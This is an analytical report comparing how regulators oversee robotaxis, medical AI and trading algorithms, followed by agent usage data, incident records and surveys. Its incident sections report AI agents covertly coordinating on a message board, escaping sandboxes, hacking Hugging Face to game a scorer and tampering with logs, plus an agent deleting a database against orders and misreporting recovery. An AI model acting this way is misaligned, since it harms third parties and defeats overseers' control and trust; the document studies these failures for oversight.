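A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three steps in the DMV's process: testing with a safety driver, testing with no driver, and full deployment. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a pilot permit allows free rides and a deployment permit allows fares. A company needs the matching DMV permit for either.

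California has had rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver since September 2014, and permits for driverless testing and deployment became available in April 2018, as CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* reported. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission gave General Motors' subsidiary Cruise the first permit for paid driverless rides. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour.

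The permits probably caused some of the delay. The CPUC didn't create a permit for paid driverless rides until November 2020. By then Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was offering driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, because Arizona required much less. But Phoenix is also an easier place to drive than San Francisco, so the technology may have been ready there sooner.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, after an accident on October 2. Another car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and moved about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), on October 3 Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV learned from another government agency that the robotaxi had moved again, asked for the rest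 of the footage and received it on October 13.

The DMV took 22 days to respond, and for half of that time it didn't have the full video. Detection was the weak step because it depended on the honesty of Cruise, the company under investigation. Stopping the cars was easy because one company ran the whole fleet. Waymo kept operating, but Cruise never resumed driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

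A regulator that can stop one careless company without stopping its competitors may find it easier to let the others expand. This is the best evidence from robotaxis for the enforcement claim, though nobody knows how California would have treated Waymo if the DMV had lacked that power.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Sacra, a research site for investors, puts the service at more than 500,000 trips a week in early November, up from about 200,000 in early 2025. Many of the cars are in California, despite the state's strict permits. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, together about half the fleet, compared with just over 500 in Phoenix.

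Permits still delay some launches. Waymo applied in January 2026 to charge for rides across 18 Californian counties, and the CPUC took more than six months to approve the application, according to 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026). The DMV had approved the same areas in 2025, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). Waymo opened in San Diego about two and a half weeks after the CPUC's decision, so the permit was probably the last thing it needed there. In Sacramento it was still validating its technology, so an earlier permit might have made little difference.

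The technology limited Waymo's use of freeways. Waymo stopped driving on them in May 2026, after videos showed its cars making mistakes in construction zones, and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that weekly rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level, then rose 24% in September. The pause was voluntary, although Waymo had seen what happened to Cruise.

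Cost and demand now seem to limit Waymo's expansion more than permits do. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Some of that loss belongs to other businesses, but Waymo has had to borrow $5 billion to expand. In California, its cars drove 18% more miles that quarter than in the previous one but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have been using some cars to prepare new areas, or that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

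Until April 2026, California barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, while companies made considerable progress with autonomous trucks in Texas. The obstacle was the ban itself, so more staff at the DMV would not have put these trucks on California's roads.

Robotaxis were operating in California before some basic enforcement tools existed. Californian police got a formal way to report a driverless car's traffic violations only in July 2026, four years after Cruise received its first permit to charge fares. The rules that introduced it also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, location or speed, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By then, Waymo's fleet had already grown into the thousands.

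The new rules also require most companies to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage, which reveals little about safety. Waymo's Californian cars had 6 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting even minor contact. A company with the same record would expect 0.3 collisions in 50,000 miles. If collisions are independent, its chance of having none is

$$e^{-0.3}\approx 74\%$$

A company whose cars crashed five times as often would still have a 22% chance of completing the test without a crash. The DMV also reviews each company's written safety case, but strong statistical evidence is available only after deployment, which is consistent with Collingridge's argument.

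### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration has much more power over medical AI than most regulators have over AI agents. If software counts as a medical device, its maker generally needs the agency's authorisation before selling it. Most makers seek 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device go through a separate review, and the riskiest need full approval. The agency can also order recalls.

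By early 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,250 AI-enabled devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). The total is higher now, but it doesn't measure how many of them doctors use. For *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched billions of claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for AI devices. By the end of that period the FDA had authorised more than 500, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had reached 10,000 claims.

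Claims data miss much of the use of AI software, because hospitals often pay for it from their own budgets without billing for it separately. Use has presumably also grown since 2023. Still, clearance was not enough to bring most of these devices into wide use. A hospital also needs a way to pay for the software, staff to connect it to existing systems, and doctors who find it worth their time.

Clearance isn't always necessary for use, either. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, without FDA clearance.

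These facts are evidence against the idea that AI in hospitals lacks a strong regulator, but they are less informative about whether hospitals themselves can catch errors. Rost points out that the FDA's review before a sale is stronger than its monitoring afterwards, which relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports. A hospital may therefore be unable to tell whether a cleared device it has bought works on its own patients, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of slow adoption in safety-critical work.

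The FDA's most useful idea for AI is the *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer can now submit with its original application for a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make after clearance, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as it normally must for a significant change. This suits models that improve with retraining. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners and promise to release a version only if it meets a stated accuracy. Using the software to look for tumours would still need a new review.

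A pre-approved change never joins the review queue, so the plan lowers $\lambda$, the arrival rate in Little's law, and the backlog shrinks even if officials work no faster. But the rule took more than five and a half years to write. The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, Congress authorised it in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

The method works only for changes that people can foresee and test. Rost warns that a system able to recognise when it is being tested could also game the agreed limits. When Rost wrote, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, so the plans had no track record with the kind of model that runs a general-purpose agent.

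### Automated trading

Financial firms automated trading on a large scale before they had to install some of the most basic controls. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, noted that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half or more of all share trading. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. The consultancy Aite Group estimated that 38% of share trading went through "naked access", in which a broker's client sends orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them first.

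On May 6, 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report that September by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and the Dow Jones index was soon down almost 1,000 points.

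An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values, some for a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. People now call the episode the flash crash.

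On August 1, 2012, a trading failure began inside a single firm, Knight Capital, which was one of the largest traders of American shares. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, where the new instructions activated old code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

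A pre-trade risk check could have prevented most of this. Software at the broker compares each order with preset limits before the order reaches the exchange. If $E$ is the firm's current exposure, $v$ is the value of the new order and $M$ is the limit, the software blocks the order when

$$E+v>M$$

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to any automatic control. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second. An automatic control would have stopped the faulty server in roughly one second, before any employee could have read a warning. The system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

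A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, not just one firm, when prices move too far, which gives people time to work out what is happening. Under current American rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. For individual shares, software rejects trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

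| Event | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market crash, October 1987 | First market-wide circuit breakers, October 1988 | 12 months |
| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | SEC approves pauses for individual shares, June 10, 2010 | 35 days |
| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | SEC requires pre-trade checks, November 3, 2010 | 6 months |
| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | Price bands start, April 8, 2013 | 35 months |
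| Knight's loss, August 1, 2012 | SEC fines Knight $12 million, October 16, 2013 | 14 months |

The six-month figure for pre-trade checks makes the SEC look slightly faster than it was, because it had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. It required brokers to have automatic limits, but the SEC brought its case only after the loss had exposed their absence. Regulators still have to find out whether a firm has switched on the software that can stop a bad order in a fraction of a second.

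Deciding who was to blame also remained slow. American prosecutors didn't charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader they accused of contributing to the flash crash, until 2015.

Automatic controls can also cause problems. On the morning of August 24, 2015, volatile trading triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, traders struggled to price the funds that held them.

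Trading is poor evidence for the enforcement claim. Firms automated about half the market while naked access was still legal, because speed made money. High-frequency trading did not boom after the SEC required pre-trade checks. The consultancy TABB Group estimated its share of American trading at 61% in 2009 and about half in 2012. Calmer, less profitable markets probably explain much of the fall, and a practice that already dominated the market had less room to grow. Even so, the growth came before the checks, which is the reverse of what the enforcement claim predicts.

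### Six governance regimes compared

Rost asks whether governance comes under more strain as AI systems become more capable relative to the people overseeing them. The paper rates six regimes on six dimensions: whether a regime can justify its decisions, hold people to account, correct or halt a system, let affected people challenge decisions, place authority at the right level, and keep working under stress. The table counts the dimensions that Rost rated "strained" or "failing".

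| Regime, in order of increasing capability gap | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Risk scores in American criminal sentencing | 3 |
| FDA regulation of AI devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The sixth regime, international nuclear inspection, is an analogy and is not ranked. Rost describes the pattern as "visible but not monotonic". Strain generally rises down the table, but the FDA shows less strain than the courts even though it oversees more complex technology. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which Rost considers too little evidence to support even a hypothesis.

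The larger problem is that institutional quality varies with AI capability across the regimes. The FDA has statutory powers and has been regulating since 1906, while AI companies write their own commitments and can rewrite them. Rost accepts that ordering the regimes by age would fit about as well as ordering them by capability. Some ratings clearly reflect weak powers. The British institute fails on correction because it can't block the release of any model, however simple. The ratings also all come from the person who designed the framework.

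Better laws could relieve the strain if weak institutions cause it, but if AI capability is the cause, stronger legal powers may help little because officials won't be able to tell when to use them. Separating the two explanations would require following one well-equipped regulator as the systems it oversees improve. The FDA will be a good case if it starts to authorise generative AI devices. Trading would also have been informative, but Rost left finance out. Trading programs act much faster than any supervisor can, but pre-trade checks still work because nobody has to understand a trading strategy to cap its losses.

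### How far the comparisons carry over to AI agents

Robotaxis, medical devices and trading programs are all easier to control than a general-purpose agent because each has a narrow task. The quality of their regulators has little to do with it. The DMV can specify the streets, speeds and weather a robotaxi may drive in. An office agent might answer email and edit a contract on the same day, and testing it on one job tells us little about how it will do the other.

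Officials in these fields also know who runs each system. The DMV could write to Cruise, and every share order reaches an exchange through a broker whom the SEC can fine. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who runs AI agents.

The harms in these fields are also relatively easy to measure. Crashes leave damaged cars, and software can add up trading losses in dollars. Limits on misleading advice or unfair treatment are harder to set. A spending limit would not have stopped the agent that sent unsolicited financial messages to 220 people.

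The three industries are also a biased sample, because governments tend to build strong controls where operators are few and harms are visible. These industries can show that a control is workable, as the five-second pause in Chicago did, or that firms will automate without one, but not how much more companies would deploy agents if enforcement improved. Comparisons within one industry are somewhat better evidence. For example, the same trucks were available in Texas and California under different rules, though the roads and the freight business also differ between the two states.

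Some agents resemble trading programs more than others. The shop's refund agent makes payments, so software checks could enforce a daily cap on them, much like Knight's $2 million limit. But the agent also talks to customers, and if it promises one a discount that the shop doesn't offer, the cap won't detect anything until the customer asks for the money.

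## Usage data and recorded incidents with autonomous agents

The best evidence on how much people let agents do comes from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use its models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from thousands of customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. For these, the researchers could study individual tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) but couldn't link them into sessions.

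### How much autonomy people grant

The researchers timed how long Claude Code worked on its own before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

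By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

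That is plausible, but experience may not be the cause. The figures on approval cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. An interruption isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

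In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' own agents, 80% appeared to come from an agent with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share is probably below 73%. However, some customers may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

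A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If people gave agents difficult work only when they could supervise it closely, human involvement would probably be higher on the complex tasks.

### Whether missing controls hold agents back

Anthropic thinks models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that METR credited Claude Opus 4.5 with tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is in human working time, and an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest runs may already have been close to the model's limit.

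Its better argument is that the longest runs lengthened steadily, without a jump when a new model came out. If capability alone had set the limit on run length, each release should have produced a jump. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff also fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The typical run lasted only 45 seconds, so many users were surely asking for less than the model could do.

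However, an overhang doesn't show that controls are missing, because users may only have small jobs or need time to learn what an agent can handle. The rise in automatic approval seems to come more from growing familiarity than from better enforcement, since these users were turning off a control they already had.

Data on where people use agents gives the enforcement claim more support. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can run code to see if it works and undo a bad change, whereas checking legal or medical work can take as much expertise as doing it. This fits the idea that agents spread first where people can easily find and correct errors. But the pattern could also arise because programmers build agents, enjoy trying new tools and keep their work in a form that software can read.

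The figures are also getting old. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Models released since then can do much longer tasks.

### What developers disclose

A single company's data can't show how agents in general work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Twenty-four of them launched or gained major new agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

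The AI Agent Index rates autonomy from level 1 to level 5, with higher levels meaning less human involvement. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser are at levels 4 and 5. According to the index's website, business agents are at level 1 or 2 while someone is designing them, but at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. For example, the person who chose each step of a refund agent's work probably won't be watching when it pays a customer.

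Developers had published safety evaluations for only four of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy, according to AI Agent Store's *AI Agent News Today* (2026). They may have tested the other nine without publishing the results. The index's researchers invited companies to correct their entries, but only 23% had replied when it came out.

A buyer comparing these agents would therefore struggle to tell which are safer. Developers sold them despite the lack of published evidence, though that lack may have deterred some cautious customers.

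### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to work together and get online, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This account comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

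| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | After an outage on July 4, security staff open an incident; they rebuild the affected service, and testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents have set up a new message board and regained internet access |
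| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and spread through them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began, but its earlier failure to get information to the people who could decide on a response was probably more important. A team had seen both warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the security incident that was opened on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they fixed the service and let testing restart. On July 17, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask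 whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running that software on these tests, so its coverage was, in Liu's terms, too low. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, the easiest improvement would have been to switch on the software it already had.

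Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the break-in "earlier this week", which means between two and five days after it began. A language model that sorts security alerts had flagged the signs. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

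Hugging Face's investigation complicates the claim that AI capability grows faster than enforcement. Better models helped the company investigate faster, so enforcement capacity can grow with AI capability. But the defenders could use that capability only after finding a model that would comply with their requests.

OpenAI asked METR and the safety research group Redwood Research to investigate independently. They identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, from about 1,300 agent transcripts. These agents sent 70,000 messages in all. About 700 took part in the attack. According to Forlini, the investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test without solving it properly. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make these answers look legitimate. OpenAI says the attack didn't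 help them, because its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer.

The task contributed to the incident. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model beforehand, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. The agents also had a great deal of computing power to keep trying. A shop could create a small version of this situation if it told its refund agent to resolve every complaint and gave it no acceptable way to fail.

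Some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was wrong and declined to join it, but this didn't protect the company because hundreds of others carried on. A deployer with many agents therefore can't rely on most of them behaving well to prevent harm.

METR and Redwood examined only July 7 to 13. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't cover the missed warnings in May, and the only detailed account of those is OpenAI's own. The incident is also weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products would behave this way, because the models were running with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the set-up it uses for ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer.

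### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI restricted its own work several times in 2026 because it couldn't control its models well enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests, more training, and monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions.

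A larger pause followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reports that the company halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Before resuming work, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which capable models use tools.

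Under the new rules, the monitoring system should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In Catalini and colleagues' model, checking is expensive because it depends on human time. But computers do most of the checking in OpenAI's system, so its cost should fall as computing gets cheaper, though people still have to judge the serious alerts.

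On September 20, an OpenAI model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

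Detection time had fallen from days to minutes, but stopping the agent had become the weak step. Staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. If this alert counted as most serious, they should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had announced this wider pause by September 26 and ended it on October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI therefore said it would confirm that the gap was closed and test the system against further attacks before restarting. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that on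 October 23 the company announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses are the most direct support so far for the enforcement claim. OpenAI had capable models and wanted to use them, but it stopped because its controls had failed and restarted after improving those controls. For those weeks, enforcement capacity was the limiting factor. But the pauses were short and mostly affected work inside one developer. The September pause ended five or six days after OpenAI announced it, about a twentieth of the latest doubling time of 110 days. OpenAI was also under investigation and had a reputation to repair, so a company under less public scrutiny might have carried on.

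### Incidents at ordinary deployers

Most companies that use agents don't have a security team monitoring what the agents do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, wrote on X that Replit's programming agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

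The "stop" step failed. Lemkin had given the agent a clear rule, but it was only an instruction, and no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating the databases agents use for development from those customers rely on, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation is the stronger protection because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

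The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon service for tracking cloud costs went down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's programming agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI and blamed human error, saying an employee's access was too broad. It said the interruption affected one service in one region of China.

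Both accounts can be true. Kiro normally asks for permission before acting, and the "decide" step failed because the employee's broad access let a destructive change go ahead without a second person's approval. Amazon then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. An employee with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, which is presumably why Amazon considers this an ordinary access problem. But an agent can carry out a bad decision before a colleague has time to question it.

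Both deployments continued with tighter controls. That supports the planning claim, because fairly simple measures would have prevented the damage. It gives little support to the enforcement claim, because both organisations had given an agent access to important systems before putting those measures in place.

### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

AI can also make detection so easy that the later steps fall behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its models have found. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed flaws were about 4% of the combined total.

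The real share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Some of the reports may also have been recent, and the count doesn't show how serious the remaining flaws were. But a model can search many programs at once, while maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm each flaw, write or check a repair, and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

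Companies that monitor agents could run into the same problem. If software flags 500 suspicious refunds a day and staff can review only 50, the backlog grows by 450 a day. A more sensitive detector would make it grow faster. The company would do better to hire reviewers, let software settle the obvious cases or stop the agent from issuing suspicious refunds.

Many of the unfixed flaws existed before AI found them, and their owners are better off knowing about them, so it would be misleading to count them simply as a loss of control. The danger is that attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws before the owners fix them.

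### What incident counts can show

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, an increase of 55%. The figures cover AI of all kinds, including deepfakes and scams, so they aren't a count of failures by autonomous agents. Nor do they show that AI became more dangerous to use. The number of recorded incidents, $N$, depends on three things:

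$$N = u \times r \times d$$

Here $u$ is the number of uses, $r$ is the chance that a use causes an incident, and $d$ is the share of incidents that someone reports and a database records. If use doubled in a year and reporting stayed the same, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean the risk per use, $r$, had fallen by 22%. Nobody knows how much AI use grew across the economy, but the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Public attention also raises $d$, because journalists and researchers look harder for incidents after a famous one.

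METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which is more relevant to agents, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. METR found more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests and included only the most interesting cases. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed reports. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is or to judge which developer has the worst models.

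In 25 of the cases METR collected, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion may not last, since most of the cases date from early 2026. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face made a large effort to tamper with records of their own actions, although enough evidence survived for METR and Redwood to reconstruct what the agents did.

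Developers' internal totals are far larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. Most had caused no known harm, and the total included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mills notes that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs but 2% of a million, and neither percentage would show how often incidents occur in ordinary use. In one experiment, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had set tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping.

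Some incidents also take months to appear in any count. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June 2026, but the authorities heard about it only in September. The incident count for a quarter can therefore rise substantially after the quarter ends.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. Logs would help most if they also recorded how many actions the agents took and how many of those were monitored. Anthropic's usage study covered almost a million tool calls but didn't count how many went wrong.

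## Surveys of what organisations say holds them back

Usage data doesn't include the agents that companies decided not to deploy, but researchers can ask managers about them. Many surveys in 2026 asked how well companies control their AI, and most reported that companies were adopting AI faster than they could control it. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) calls this a recurring finding in most of the research the firm reads or conducts. Fewer surveys asked what stops companies from deploying more agents, the question that matters for the enforcement claim.

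### The Vanson Bourne survey

The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The consultancy Avanade probably paid for the survey, since the article quotes its chief executive on the results.

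Again, 87% of respondents said that AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of them also wanted more effective control, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. These wishes are compatible, since a manager can approve a refund agent sooner if software caps what it can pay out. But few managers would say that their controls need no improvement, and a manager can want better controls even after deploying every agent the company has a use for.

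The question about barriers is more informative. Only 36% of respondents named security, governance or regulatory concerns among the biggest barriers to their company becoming a leader in AI. That answer includes concerns about strict laws as well as weak controls, so the share held back by weak controls is presumably smaller.

### Where the headline figures come from

Smarsh, which sells software for archiving and monitoring business communications, announced in July that 55% of enterprises were deploying AI but only 26% had governance fully aligned with the pace. Smarsh's *Enterprises Are Deploying AI Faster Than They Can Govern It* (2026) presents the 26% as the share whose governance is keeping pace. But Corporate Compliance Insights' *Only 26% of Companies Say Governance Frameworks Are Fully Aligned* (2026) reports that another 57% said their governance was keeping pace with some gaps,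 so 83% were at least roughly keeping up.

The sample was also very small. FTI Consulting, which ran the survey, spoke to 114 Americans involved in monitoring and archiving communications, and reported on 47 of them who worked at large financial companies. Each of the ten percentages that Smarsh and Corporate Compliance Insights published matches a whole number of people out of 47, when rounded. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the percentages came from the full 114. If they came from the 47, the 26% is 12 people.

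In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the security company Token Security, 82% of organisations had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 68% had high confidence in their visibility of agents. These figures come from the association's announcement, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) credits the survey with a different finding, that organisations report 82% confidence in governing their agents yet actively monitor only 47.1% of them. The announcement doesn't support this, because its 82% refers to the discovery of unknown agents and it gives no figure for the share of agents monitored.

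The 47% probably comes from a survey of 750 technology executives commissioned by Gravitee (2026), which sells tools for managing agents. Gravitee announced that 47% of agents were *not* actively monitored or secured, which reverses the meaning. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use the figure both ways in different parts of their paper. Gravitee's estimate that more than 1.5 million of about 3 million agents are ungoverned doesn't show which version is right, because 47% of 3 million is 1.4 million and 53% is 1.6 million. In either case, executives estimated that roughly half of the agents went unmonitored.
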